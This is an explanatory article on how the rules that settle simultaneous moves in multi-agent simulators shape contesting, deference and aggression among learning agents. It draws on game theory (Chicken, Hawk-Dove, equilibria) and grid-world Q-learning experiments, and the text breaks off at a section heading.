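# How Rules for Settling Simultaneous Moves Shape Aggression Between Artificial Agents

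## What a conflict resolution rule is

Researchers often use simulators to study how artificial agents compete and cooperate. A simulator is a small computer-run world in which several agents choose actions at the same moment and a program then works out the result. Many of these worlds are grids where agents move from cell to cell, collect items and, in some cases, fire beams or shots at one another. The agents usually learn by trial and error, and researchers then judge from their behavior how aggressive or cooperative they have become.

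Suppose two agents stand on either side of a cell that contains an apple and has room for only one agent. In the same step, both choose to move in. Both could stay where they are and leave the apple untouched. The program could also let one agent in, either by always choosing the one that comes first in its list, by tossing a coin, or by favouring the stronger agent. All of these outcomes are consistent with the agents' choices, so the programmer has to add a rule that picks one.

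A *conflict* is a set of simultaneous actions that cannot all take effect, and the *conflict resolution rule* is the part of the simulator that decides what happens in a conflict. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a popular library of multi-agent simulators, calls conflict resolution "tie-breaking" and says that even a slightly complex simulator has to do it in a great many places.

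### The rule as part of the game

The usual mathematical model of such a world is the *Markov game*, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 (Farina, *Topics in Multiagent Learning*, 2024). *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) proposed it for learning agents because the older single-agent model can only treat other agents as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour.

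Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, define a Markov game by five elements: the number of agents, the set of possible states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function, and a reward function for each agent. A state s is a full description of the world at one moment, including where everyone stands and which apples remain. The *joint action* a lists the actions that all agents choose in one step. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the agents choose a. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward an agent receives for that transition.

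The conflict resolution rule sits inside T. Write o for an outcome, meaning a list of which attempts succeed and which fail. Let ρ(o | s, a) be the probability that the rule produces that outcome, and let U(s′ | s, o) stand for the rest of the program, which moves the agents and regrows the apples. Then

T(s′ | s, a) = Σₒ ρ(o | s, a) · U(s′ | s, o)

In the apple example, let a be the joint action in which both agents step in, and suppose nothing else in the world changes. If the rule stops both agents, T puts probability 1 on the state they are already in. If agent 1 always wins, T puts probability 1 on the state in which agent 1 stands in the cell and has the apple. If a coin toss decides, T puts probability one half on that state and one half on the state in which agent 2 stands in the cell and has the apple. The three transition functions agree wherever the agents' actions are compatible,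 but they define three different games. Because R depends on s′, changing the rule can change the rewards agents receive even when the map, the actions and the reward function stay the same.

The model also assumes that the current state contains everything that determines the next one. So if a program rotates priority among agents, the state must include whose turn it is. Agents that cannot observe this will see the outcomes of conflicts as random.

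A *rule swap* means changing only the rule and measuring behaviour again. Belgacem and Fatès (2012), in *Robustness of multi-agent models*, did this with turmites, simple agents that follow fixed instructions. Each turmite flips the colour of its cell, turns left or right according to the old colour, and steps forward. They combined three ways of ordering the updates with three rules. "Allow" lets any number of turmites share a cell. "Exclude" keeps conflicting turmites in place and stops them turning, while "Turn-and-See" keeps them in place but lets them turn. The patterns changed even though the instructions stayed the same. An even-numbered row of turmites repeatedly returned to its starting arrangement, but only under Allow with simultaneous updates. Four turmites in a square glided across the grid under Allow with any update order, but not under the other rules. Two turmites locked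 each other in place permanently only under Turn-and-See with simultaneous updates. Since turmites do not learn, these differences are direct effects of the updating and conflict rules, and they do not show how learning agents would adapt to each rule.

### One step of a simulator

A simulator that treats actions as simultaneous repeats the same sequence at every step.

1. The program gives each agent its observation, which may cover the whole state or only the nearby cells.
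2. Each agent chooses an action without seeing what the others choose.
3. The program compares the chosen actions and finds the conflicts among them.
4. It applies the conflict resolution rule, moves the agents whose attempts succeeded and removes the apple if somebody got it.
5. It computes the rewards.

The reason for separating agents' choices from their effects goes back to a model that Jacques Ferber and Jean-Pierre Müller published in 1996. Artificial intelligence researchers had long treated an action as directly changing the state of the world. *IRM4MLS* (2013), which extends the model to simulations with several levels, repeats Ferber and Müller's objections that this view handles simultaneous actions poorly and makes an action's result depend on the agent performing it while ignoring what the others do. Ferber and Müller therefore split action into "influences", which are the agents'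 attempts, and a "reaction", which the environment computes from all the attempts together. *Engineering hierarchical complex systems* (2012) places the detection and settlement of conflicts in the reaction, so the conflict resolution rule is part of that step.

Chevrier and Fatès (2008), in *Multi-agent Systems as Discrete Dynamical Systems*, express the idea as four functions. Three belong to the individual agent and cover perceiving, deciding and updating its own memory. The fourth takes every agent's attempts as input and is the only one that can change positions or cells. A turmite therefore attempts to move forward, and the fourth function determines whether it does.

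Terry and colleagues point out that most programs process agents one at a time even when they present the actions as simultaneous. Suppose Alice and Bob both observe an empty square and try to enter it. The program handles Alice first, so by the time it reaches Bob the square is full and his observation is out of date. If the programmer wrote no conflict resolution rule, the order in which the program handles agents acts as one. Terry and colleagues propose letting agents act in turn, each with a fresh observation. This keeps Bob from acting on outdated information, but Alice still gets the square if her turn comes first.

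Simulators often handle the joint action in an ad hoc way, according to Maisonhaute and colleagues. They examined five widely used software tools and found that the same component generally computes both the effects of actions and the rewards. To swap one rule for another, a researcher therefore usually has to edit the environment's code, which may be one reason tests that compare rules are rare.

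### Kinds of conflict

The most careful vocabulary for conflicts comes from multi-agent pathfinding, which plans routes for many robots or vehicles so that they never collide. In that field, a valid plan must not contain any conflicts. In a simulator with learning agents, conflicts do happen and the program has to handle them, but the distinctions in that vocabulary still apply.

The simplest conflict is two agents occupying the same cell at the same time. In *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2019), Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues knew of no work on classical multi-agent pathfinding that allows this. Two agents may also try to swap cells. The survey *Where Paths Collide* (2025) counts this as a collision too, though Stern and colleagues mention work on robots that hand over loads, where swapping is allowed. Three or more agents can also rotate in a ring, each moving into the next one's cell.

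Opinions differ most on following, where one agent enters a cell that another is vacating. Most planning methods based on search allow it, as does *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025), while the branch that treats agents as pebbles on a board forbids it. The Exclude rule of Belgacem and Fatès also forbids it, so a turmite stays put if its target cell is occupied at the start of the step, even if the occupant is leaving. In their row of turmites, each heads for the cell of the one ahead, so under Exclude only the turmite at the front can move. A program that allows following has to determine whether the first agent will actually leave before it can tell whether the second can move, and the first agent's move may depend on a third. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications*, describe the same chain among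 agents that coordinate: if A depends on B and B on C, then coordinating A and B has to involve C.

Two other kinds of conflict fall outside pathfinding. In the first, agents in different cells may reach for the same item, or two agents may try to change the same thing. When two turmites share a cell and both flip its colour, for example, the program can flip it once or let the two flips cancel out. In the second, two agents may attack each other in the same step. If a hit removes its target, the rule must specify whether an agent that has just been hit still gets to attack.

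### Families of rules

The table gives the typical form of each rule for three of these conflicts. Programs vary, and many use different rules for movement and attacks.

| Rule | Two agents try to take one apple | One agent enters a cell that another is leaving | Two agents shoot each other, and a hit removes the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit everything | Both enter the cell; the apple needs a further rule | The follower enters | Both shots count |
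| Mutual blocking: no agent in a conflict gets what it tried to take | Neither gets it | The follower stays, if the program treats following as a conflict | Neither shot counts |
| Fixed priority: the same agent wins every conflict, often because the program processes it first | The first agent in the list gets it | The follower enters only if the leaving agent comes earlier in the list | Only the first agent's shot counts |
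| Random arbitration: a lot picks the winner of each conflict | Each gets it half the time | The follower enters, since nobody else tries to take the cell | A lot picks the shot that counts |
| Random execution order: the program applies actions one after another in an order it draws afresh each step | Each gets it half the time | The follower enters half the time | Only the shot that comes first in that step's order counts |
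| Priority by position, strength or speed | The better placed, stronger or faster agent gets it | The follower enters, since nobody else tries to take the cell | Only the stronger or faster agent's shot counts |

Random arbitration and random execution order match in the apple column but differ in the next one. Under random execution order, a single draw determines everything that happens in the step, including moves that no other agent contests.

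A rule of the simulator is also different from a convention among the agents. Sun and colleagues list priority orders as one way agents coordinate, for example through an agreed ranking by which some give way to others. If two agents in a simulator with mutual blocking follow a ranking that puts agent 1 first, agent 1 will get every apple, as it would under fixed priority, but the reason is that agent 2 has stopped trying to take them.

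### How agents learn, and where learning can settle

A *policy* maps each state, or each observation, to probabilities of taking the available actions. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent starts with an arbitrary policy, acts, receives rewards and adjusts the policy to earn more. It tries to maximise the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the next reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

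*Independent learners* each run this process alone and treat the other agents as part of the environment, which keeps changing because those agents are learning too. With a *shared policy*, all agents use one set of parameters, trained on all the agents' experience. Sharing makes training more efficient, but if the observation does not include an agent's place in the list, a shared policy cannot produce one behaviour for the agent that always wins conflicts and another for the agent that always loses them.

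A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per agent, such that no agent can earn more by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Under mutual blocking, "agent 1 steps in and agent 2 waits" is a Nash equilibrium of a single step at the apple, and so is the reverse. A game can have several equilibria, some of them worse for every agent than an outcome that is not an equilibrium. Learning also does not always reach an equilibrium. Maisonhaute and colleagues recount a rock-paper-scissors experiment by Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso in which a simple learner did not converge to the equilibrium, but a variant that learns faster when losing did. Calculating an equilibrium for a given rule therefore gives a prediction about learned behaviour that still has to be tested with a training run.

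In a *correlated equilibrium*, a shared device draws a joint action at random and shows each agent only its own part, and no agent can gain by disobeying. At the apple, a traffic light could signal one agent to go and the other to wait. Under mutual blocking, the agent with the red light gains nothing in that step by going anyway, since both agents would then stay where they are. The traffic light makes its draw before the agents choose, so they can avoid the conflict, whereas random arbitration makes its draw after they have collided.

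### Behaviours that a log can show

Words such as "aggressive" suggest a character or a motive, but a simulator's log can contain only the state at each step, each agent's attempt, the outcome and the rewards. The attempts matter as much as the outcomes because, under mutual blocking, two agents that both try to move onto an apple for a hundred steps leave the same record of positions as two agents that stand still.

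*Contesting* means trying to take something that another agent may try to take in the same step. An agent's contesting rate is the number of steps in which it made such an attempt, divided by the number in which it could have.

*Grabbing* is contesting an item or place regardless of what the other agent is expected to do. Identifying it requires an estimate of the other agent's next action, and the simplest estimate is how often that agent took the action in the same situation before. If it stepped toward the apple three times out of four, the estimate is 75%. An agent is grabbing if, over multiple steps, it contests about as often when this estimate is high as when it is low. *Deference* is giving up a contested item or place because another agent is expected to take it. An agent is deferring if, over multiple steps, it contests less often when the estimate is high but readily takes the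 same apple when alone.

*Blocking* means occupying a place in order to keep another agent out. It is different from mutual blocking, which is a rule. A log doesn't show an agent's purpose, so it can only provide a proxy for blocking: the agent stays in a cell that the other needs to pass through, collects nothing there, and spends less time in that cell in matched runs without the other agent.

*Aggression* is behaviour that reduces another agent's access to resources or its ability to act. The measure counts the items the other agent loses and the steps it spends unable to move or out of the game, compared with runs in which the first agent does something else. Grabbing, blocking and shooting count as aggression when they have that effect, regardless of what produced the behaviour. The count also depends on the conflict resolution rule. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both step toward the apple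 every time. If agent 1 has fixed priority, it loses no apples to agent 2. It loses half of them under random arbitration and all of them under mutual blocking, though agent 2's policy is the same in all three cases.

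## How the rule changes the payoff from contesting

Two agents that always move toward the same apple lose different numbers of apples under different rules. Agents that learn, however, adjust their behavior to what contesting an apple earns them, which depends largely on the rule.

Suppose two agents face one contested cell for a single step, and each chooses Go or Yield. An agent that goes alone gets the item in the cell, worth V = 1. An agent that yields gets its *outside option*, o = 0.2, whatever the other agent does. This is what it earns by leaving the item alone, perhaps from a smaller apple nearby. If both go, each receives X on average, and the conflict resolution rule determines X. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

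### How often agents go

Suppose the other agent goes with probability p. Going then pays (1 − p)V + pX on average, and yielding pays o. A *symmetric equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which both agents use the same p. If p lies between 0 and 1, going and yielding must pay the same, because otherwise an agent would earn more by always choosing the better one. Setting (1 − p)V + pX equal to o and solving for p gives

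p = (V − o) / (V − X)

The formula holds when X is below o. When X is above o, going has a higher payoff than yielding, whatever the other agent does. Go is then the *dominant* action, and both agents always choose it.

Under mutual blocking, agents that collide get nothing, so X = 0 and p = 0.8 / 1, or 80%. They collide 64% of the time. If each also loses 1 for colliding, X = −1 and p = 0.8 / 2, or 40%. Collisions drop to 16%, but the agents are no better off, because in both equilibria each gets 0.2 on average, the same as from yielding. With the penalty, both agents yield and leave the item untaken 36% of the time, compared with 4% without the penalty.

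With random arbitration, each agent wins half of the collisions, so X = 0.5. That is more than the outside option of 0.2, so both agents always go. Random execution order and a rule that cuts the item in half give the same result here. With n agents in the collision, each wins only 1/n of the time. Once n exceeds five, a collision among all of them is worth less than 0.2 to each agent, and it no longer makes sense for everyone to go.

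If the program lets both agents collect the full item, X = 1 and both go 100% of the time without reducing each other's payoff. They contest just as often under random arbitration, but there an agent that goes instead of yielding cuts the other's payoff from 1 to 0.5. The contesting rate alone is therefore a poor measure of aggression.

Fixed priority gives the two agents different values of X. Agent 1 wins every collision and gets 1, so it always goes. Agent 2 gets 0 in a collision and 0.2 by yielding, so its best reply is to yield. This is the only equilibrium. But if agent 1 is still learning and its random actions make it yield more than 20% of the time, agent 2 earns more by going.

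Many rules lie between a fair lottery and fixed priority. If an agent wins a fraction w of collisions and a collision carries no other penalty, it earns w on average when both go, so it should always go if w is above 0.2. Even an agent that wins only a quarter of its collisions would go every time. The same calculation applies to priority by strength or speed when the outcome is uncertain and the agents cannot affect their odds, but a different one is needed when effort improves an agent's chance of winning.

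Changing how much food lies elsewhere on the map can affect contesting as much as changing the rule, because it changes the outside option o. In a bare grid world, an agent that leaves an apple alone may have nothing else to collect, so o = 0. Under mutual blocking, going then never gives a lower payoff than yielding, and under fixed priority agent 2 loses nothing by stepping in every time. Raising o makes yielding more attractive. With o = 0.6, Go is no longer dominant under random arbitration, and the formula gives p = 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%.

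### Total payoff and inequality

Mutual blocking also has equilibria in which one agent takes the item and the other yields, and a shared signal adds another equilibrium. The table compares these equilibria with the results of the other rules.

| Rule and equilibrium | How often agents 1 and 2 go | How often both go | Average payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual blocking, both agents randomise | 80%, 80% | 64% | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 |
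| Mutual blocking with a penalty of 1, both agents randomise | 40%, 40% | 16% | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Mutual blocking, with or without the penalty, one taker and one yielder | 100%, 0% | 0% | 1, 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Mutual blocking, with or without the penalty, with a traffic light | 50%, 50% | 0% | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Random winner | 100%, 100% | 100% | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Fixed priority for agent 1 | 100%, 0% | 0% | 1, 0.2 | 1.2 |
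| Both collect | 100%, 100% | 100% | 1, 1 | 2.0 |

Choosing the winner at random gives the agents equal payoffs on average, but the loser has already given up its outside option, so every collision wastes 0.2. Fixed priority avoids this waste but gives agent 1 five times as much as agent 2. Mutual blocking can produce the same behaviour and payoffs as fixed priority, except that either agent could be the taker.

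The traffic light is the correlated equilibrium from the apple example, with a coin toss deciding who gets the green light. Under mutual blocking, an agent that runs a red light earns 0 instead of the 0.2 it would get by yielding. Under random arbitration, it earns 0.5, so the light fails. Under fixed priority, agent 1 can ignore every red light and still get the item. The light therefore works only if a collision leaves each agent worse off than yielding would.

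Agents may not need an actual signal to coordinate. Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues had people play a similar game repeatedly without one (*On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, 2021). When the screen showed what each action had earned them so far, and little else, their combined choices were closer to a correlated equilibrium than to any Nash equilibrium. When it showed what they would have earned by choosing differently, their choices came closer to one person taking and the other yielding.

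### Chicken and Hawk-Dove

With X below o, the contested cell is close to a well-known game called Chicken. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) describes it as two cars approaching a crossing from different roads, each of which can stop or go. Four payoffs define it. T goes to the driver who goes while the other stops, R to each driver if both stop, S to the one who stops while the other goes, and P to each if they crash. The game is Chicken when T > R > S > P. Repeating the calculation for the contested cell with these four payoffs gives

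p = (T − R) / (T − R + S − P)

In the contested cell, R and S are both 0.2 because yielding pays the same whatever the other agent does. This puts the game on the edge of Chicken, since yielding together pays each agent no more than yielding to one that takes. That affects which signals are best. In standard Chicken, two agents who both yield may earn more in total than one who takes and one who yields, so a good signal sometimes tells both to yield. In the contested cell, that signal would leave the item uncollected.

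Biologists use a version of Chicken, now called Hawk-Dove, to study fights between animals. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why fights within a species usually resemble a "limited war" and rarely cause serious injury. Restraint was commonly explained by its benefit to the species, but they used game theory and computer simulations to show that it also benefits the individual animal. Maynard Smith recalled in an interview with Web of Stories that he invented the game during the Vietnam War, building on Price's idea, and took its name from the politics of the time.

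In that game, two animals meet over a resource worth v. A Hawk fights for it and a Dove gives way. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets v and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves get v/2 each. Two Hawks fight and do harm worth c, so each gets (v − c)/2 on average. The symmetric equilibrium is to play Hawk with probability v/c when c is larger than v, and Hawk is dominant when c is smaller.

A simulator with random arbitration and no penalty for colliding is like Hawk-Dove with c, the harm from losing a fight, set to zero. Two agents that both fight split the resource on average, and neither risks injury. In Hawk-Dove, restraint comes from that risk, so when agents never defer in such a simulator, the reason may simply be that the risk is missing.

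Hawk-Dove also differs from the contested cell in that two Doves share the resource. Suppose two agents that both yield split the item's extra value, V − o = 0.8, so each gets 0.6 instead of 0.2. Under mutual blocking, the general formula then gives p = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 67%, down from 80%. A designer can therefore reduce contesting by rewarding mutual restraint, without changing the conflict resolution rule.

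### Separate learners and a shared policy

Under mutual blocking, the contested cell has three equilibria: agent 1 takes it and agent 2 yields, the reverse, or each agent tries to take it 80% of the time. The equilibrium that learning agents reach depends largely on whether they share a policy.

Suppose two separate learners each go 80% of the time, and chance then pushes agent 1 up to 82% and agent 2 down to 78%. Agent 2 now leaves the cell free 22% of the time, so going gives agent 1 an average payoff of 0.22, slightly more than yielding, and agent 1 learns to go more often. Going gives agent 2 only 0.18, so agent 2 learns to go less often, which makes going even better for agent 1. The gap keeps growing until one agent always takes the item and the other always yields.

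When the agents share a policy, both shift to going 82% of the time together. Going then gives each a payoff of 0.18, less than yielding, so the policy drifts back toward 80%. The 80% mixture is therefore stable for two copies of one learner, although it is unstable for two agents that learn separately.

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, analysed this contrast with populations of players instead of learning programs. They used *replicator dynamics*, a model in which an action spreads in proportion to how much better it does than average. Applied to the contested cell, with p₁ and p₂ as the agents' chances of going, it gives

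dp₁/dt = p₁(1 − p₁)[(V − o) − p₂(V − X)]

dp₂/dt = p₂(1 − p₂)[(V − o) − p₁(V − X)]

Near the mixture, a small gap between p₁ and p₂ grows at the rate p(1 − p)(V − X). The rate is 0.16 under mutual blocking and 0.48 with the penalty of 1, so in this model roles form about three times as fast with the penalty. If the agents share a policy, p₁ and p₂ stay equal and converge to the mixture from any starting point between 0 and 1.

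Oprea and colleagues tested the prediction on people, using v = 12 and c = 18, for which the mixture is two-thirds Hawk. They ran eight sessions, nearly all with 12 participants. In half of the two-minute periods everyone played against everyone else, and in the other half two groups played only against each other. Participants did not know which arrangement was in force. When everyone played everyone, Hawk play settled near two-thirds and the players earned about 55% of the possible total. When the two groups faced each other, one became mostly Hawks and the other mostly Doves. The split was incomplete, but it raised earnings to 77% of the possible total and made them much more unequal. Martínez Martínez studied mixtures of the two arrangements in *Three essays on equilibrium selection with coupled populations* and found a pattern of behaviour that neither produces alone.

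Theorems support the same conclusion for "follow the regularised leader", a family of learning algorithms that favour actions with good past results but limit how sharply they commit to them. An equilibrium is *strict* if each agent has a single best action given what the others do, as the taker and the yielder have under mutual blocking. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) proves that an equilibrium that is not strict cannot be both stable and attracting under these algorithms. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) proves that strict equilibria are stable and attracting, even for agents that see only their own payoffs.

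*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) shows that learners can still stay near some mixtures under a weaker notion of stability. Its theorem rules this out when all agents could do better together, after removing the part of each agent's payoff that its own choice cannot affect. The theorem therefore rules out this weaker stability for the 80% mixture. That mixture is also a bad outcome in the original payoffs, since each agent would earn 0.36 instead of 0.2 if both went only 40% of the time.

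In several experiments, agents that learned separately split into takers and yielders. In *Emergent Correlated Equilibrium through Synchronized Exploration*, Beliaev, Wang and colleagues had agents play Chicken repeatedly and gave each a private signal that worked like a traffic light. Agents trained with three common learning methods ignored the signal, and one ended up daring while the other gave way. Agents learned to follow the signal only when the experimenters made them try random actions at the same moments, and even that failed in a more complex grid game. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) found the same split between two agents crossing a grid with a penalty for colliding. The agent that found its goal first learned to go straight.

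*Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to groups of six. Each agent had its own neural network and knew only which opponent it was facing in a game of Chicken. The payoffs were 5 for a lone Hawk, 0 each for two Doves, −2 for a Dove facing a Hawk and −10 each for two Hawks. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each agent would play Hawk about 38% of the time. The agents formed pecking orders instead, with one agent in each pair playing Hawk and the other Dove. The 300 groups produced 248 different pecking orders. When the experimenters made it harder for agents to recognise their opponents, the roles weakened.

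Rachum and colleagues define an agent's aggressiveness as the share of rounds in which it plays Hawk. All their agents had the same learning algorithm and payoffs, yet their scores ranged between 0 and 1 depending on how many others each agent dominated. The score therefore reflected an agent's place in its particular group, and the same agent could score very differently if trained in a new group. None of these experiments changed the conflict resolution rule, so they support the prediction about separate learners but not the percentages for each rule.

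Training methods can also keep separate learners from splitting. Many algorithms add an *entropy bonus*, a reward for acting unpredictably that encourages exploration. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) studied teams with a common reward and found that a strong enough bonus keeps their policies symmetric, while errors in the agents' estimates of future reward can break the symmetry. In a similar calculation for the contested cell under mutual blocking, the symmetric mixture becomes stable for separate learners once the weight on the bonus exceeds about 0.23, and the agents then go about 65% of the time. Frequent collisions between two agents may therefore be an effect of the weight on the bonus rather than of the rule.

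Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) showed in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* that when agents share a policy, each training update on average improves the reward of one randomly chosen agent while the others keep using the current policy. Under certain conditions, this leads to a symmetric equilibrium, which at the contested cell is where each agent goes 80% of the time. Training the shared policy on the agents' total reward would instead favour going 40% of the time, which maximises that total when both agents must use the same p.

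Sharing has this effect only if the agents' observations look alike. If the observations show that one agent is west of the apple and the other is east, a shared policy can learn that only the western agent goes for the apple. A view centred on the agent and turned to face forward would hide this difference. Adding each agent's number to its observation makes the agents distinguishable again, and *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that a single network can then learn to act differently for each agent.

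A random number can do the same job. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, tested a game in which two agents succeed only if they choose different actions. Shared policies without random numbers succeeded about half the time, no better than guessing. They then gave every agent a fresh random number at each step, let all agents see the numbers, and built the network so that each agent ignores agents with lower numbers. The success rate rose to 100%. At the contested cell, a policy that lets the agent with the higher number go would work like the traffic light and earn each agent 0.6.

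### When the rule decides whether an equilibrium exists

A one-step game with finitely many actions always has at least one equilibrium if agents can randomise, so the rule at a single grid cell can change which equilibria exist but cannot remove them all. If agents choose from a continuous range, such as possible positions, speeds or times to act, the game may have no equilibrium.

*Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules* (Simon and Zame, 1990) studies games in which payoffs jump when two players make the same choice. It proposes treating the rule that divides the payoff at such points as part of the solution instead of fixing it in advance. *On the existence of approximate equilibria and sharing rule solutions* (Bich and Laraki, 2017) retells Simon and Zame's example of two psychologists choosing offices along a highway that runs from 0 to 4. One may practise only in California,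 from 0 to 3, and the other only in Oregon, from 3 to 4. Each earns the length of highway closer to their own office than to the other's. If both locate at the border, a rule gives each 2.

The Oregon psychologist always does best at the border. The Californian then earns more by moving closer to it, with a payoff of 2.95 at 2.9 and 2.995 at 2.99. At the border itself, however, the even split cuts the Californian's payoff to 2. The Californian therefore has no best location, and the game has no equilibrium. Changing only the rule at the border, so that the Californian gets 3 and the Oregonian 1, creates an equilibrium in which both locate at the border and neither can gain by leaving.

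Simon and Zame proved that such a repair always exists for a broad class of games if players can randomise. The repaired rule changes payoffs only where they jump, and only to values in line with the payoffs at nearby choices. As another example, suppose two agents bid in an auction where the winner pays its own bid, and the item is worth 1 to agent 1 and 0.6 to agent 2. If a coin toss settles ties, agent 1 wants to bid just above 0.6, but there is no lowest bid above 0.6. If ties go to agent 1, bidding exactly 0.6 is enough.

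A simulator with a continuous range of speeds can have the same gap, though the practical effect may be small. Bich and Laraki show that the highway game with the even split still has an approximate equilibrium, in which the Californian stands just short of the border and could gain very little by moving. Learners might appear to have settled there while still edging forward.

### Repeated steps, unknown payoffs and reputation

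The percentages for the contested cell assume a single step, known payoffs and agents with no history together. Under mutual blocking, letting agents try again makes a large difference. Suppose the item remains after a collision, the agents face the same choice in the next step, and future rewards are weighted by γ = 0.9. In the symmetric equilibrium the next attempt is worth 0.2, the same as yielding, so delaying it by one step raises X from 0 to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The formula then gives p = 0.8 / 0.82, or about 98%. On average, the two agents would block each other for about 20 steps before at least one gave up, and each would still earn only 0.2.

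Learners also start without knowing the payoffs. Early in training, the other agent may go about half the time. Under mutual blocking, the average payoff from going is then 0.5, and both agents learn to go. With the penalty of 1, the average payoff from going is 0, and both first learn to yield. A short training run could therefore show frequent contesting in one world and almost none in the other, and neither result would be an equilibrium. Weapons change the payoffs further, since an agent that strikes first may stop the other from acting.

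Past encounters can affect even agents with no understanding of reputation. Rachum and colleagues moved trained agents into groups of untrained ones. An experienced agent kept playing Hawk against newcomers who had taken the places of opponents it used to dominate, so those newcomers lost heavily whenever they played Hawk too. Two experienced agents among four newcomers were enough for the newcomers to reproduce the old pecking order among themselves, with a median match of 80%.

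## Rules that stop every agent in a collision

Under mutual blocking, two agents that try to enter the same cell both stay where they are. The program works out where each agent would end up if it were alone, finds the cells that more than one agent would enter, and cancels those moves. Cancelling a move can cause a new conflict, because any agent following the stopped one must stop too, so the program repeats the check until no conflicts remain. In a crowd, a single collision can hold up a whole line of agents.

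In the simplest version, *bounce back*, a collision leaves the world unchanged. Deterministic agents whose policies depend only on the current state will then collide again at every later step. Random exploration during training can hide this problem. Suppose each of two blocked agents picks one of five actions at random 5% of the time. Each then departs from its usual action in 4% of steps, and at least one of them does so in about 8%, so a blockage lasts about 13 steps on average. If the researcher switches exploration off for the final test, the same two agents stay stuck permanently.

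Programs differ in how much of a blocked attempt they cancel. Turn-and-See still lets a blocked turmite turn, so it may try a different cell at the next step. Programs also differ in what they treat as a collision. In the grid game of *Partial-Information Q-Learning for General Two-Player Stochastic Games* (2023), agents bounce back and lose reward both when they meet and when they walk off the map. An agent that cannot see its surroundings cannot tell whether it hit a rival or the edge of the map. This ambiguity may be one reason that agents without access to the state failed to learn the game's best equilibrium, in which both reach their targets at the same moment.

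Many designers add a penalty to the blocking, but a program can have the penalty alone. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) lets two agents share a cell on a three-by-three grid whose halves connect only through the centre. The agents can cross together, but each loses 5 points for every step in which it shares a cell, compared with 1 point for each ordinary step before it reaches the goal.

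### Two grid games

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, tested learning agents in two grid games that other researchers have since reused. In both, the agents start in the bottom corners of a three-by-three grid. In the first game, each agent heads for its own goal in the opposite top corner. In the second, both head for a single goal in the middle of the top row. Reaching a goal earns 100 points, and agents that collide bounce back and lose 1. *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* (Zehfroosh and Tanner, 2020) describes an exception for the goal cell, where two agents that arrive together can both score.

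The shared-goal game is much like the contested cell. The quick route to the goal runs through the middle of the bottom row, which has room for only one agent. Each agent can also go straight up from its corner, but a barrier there stops it half the time. If the agent gets through on its first attempt, it reaches the goal at the same time as the agent that took the middle, and both score 100. If it fails, the other agent arrives first and the game ends. An agent that yields the middle therefore scores about 50 points on average.

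Greenwald and Hall (2003), in *Correlated-Q Learning*, ran several kinds of learner on these grids. All of them build on Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets how far each new result moves the estimate.

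An ordinary Q-learner ignores the other agent's action and keeps one estimate for going to the middle. A collision leaves it where it was, so s′ is the same state as s. With γ = 0.9, an estimate of 90 for going to the middle then moves toward −1 + 0.9 × 90 = 80. Further collisions lower it until the estimate for going to the barrier is higher. In the shared-goal game, Greenwald and Hall's two ordinary Q-learners ended up with average scores of 49 and 100. They would earn the same scores if one always yielded the middle and the other always took it.

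Optimistic learners, which use a method called friend-Q, keep an estimate for every joint action and assume that the other agent will choose the action that is best for the learner. They never stopped colliding, and their score was −10⁴, the penalty for ten thousand collisions. They learn that colliding is bad, but this lowers only their estimate for the joint action in which both agents go. Their estimate for "I go and the other yields" stays high, and they act on that estimate.

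Even agents that want the same thing can have a version of this problem. Bab and Brafman (2008), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, studied teams in which every agent receives the same reward. They point out that friend-Q cannot choose between equally good joint actions. If "A crosses first" and "B crosses first" are worth the same, each agent may act on a different plan. They fix this by giving all agents the same ordering of joint actions, so that every agent breaks the tie in the same way. A shared ordering would not help in the shared-goal game, where each agent's favourite joint action is the one where it takes the middle.

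Greenwald and Hall also tested foe-Q, in which each agent assumes the other will do as much damage as it can. Agents using it tended to "cower in the corners". Under mutual blocking, a hostile agent can stop another by trying to enter the same cell each time. If every attempt to move may fail and lose the agent a point, standing still gives the best guaranteed result.

### Separating the rule from the algorithm

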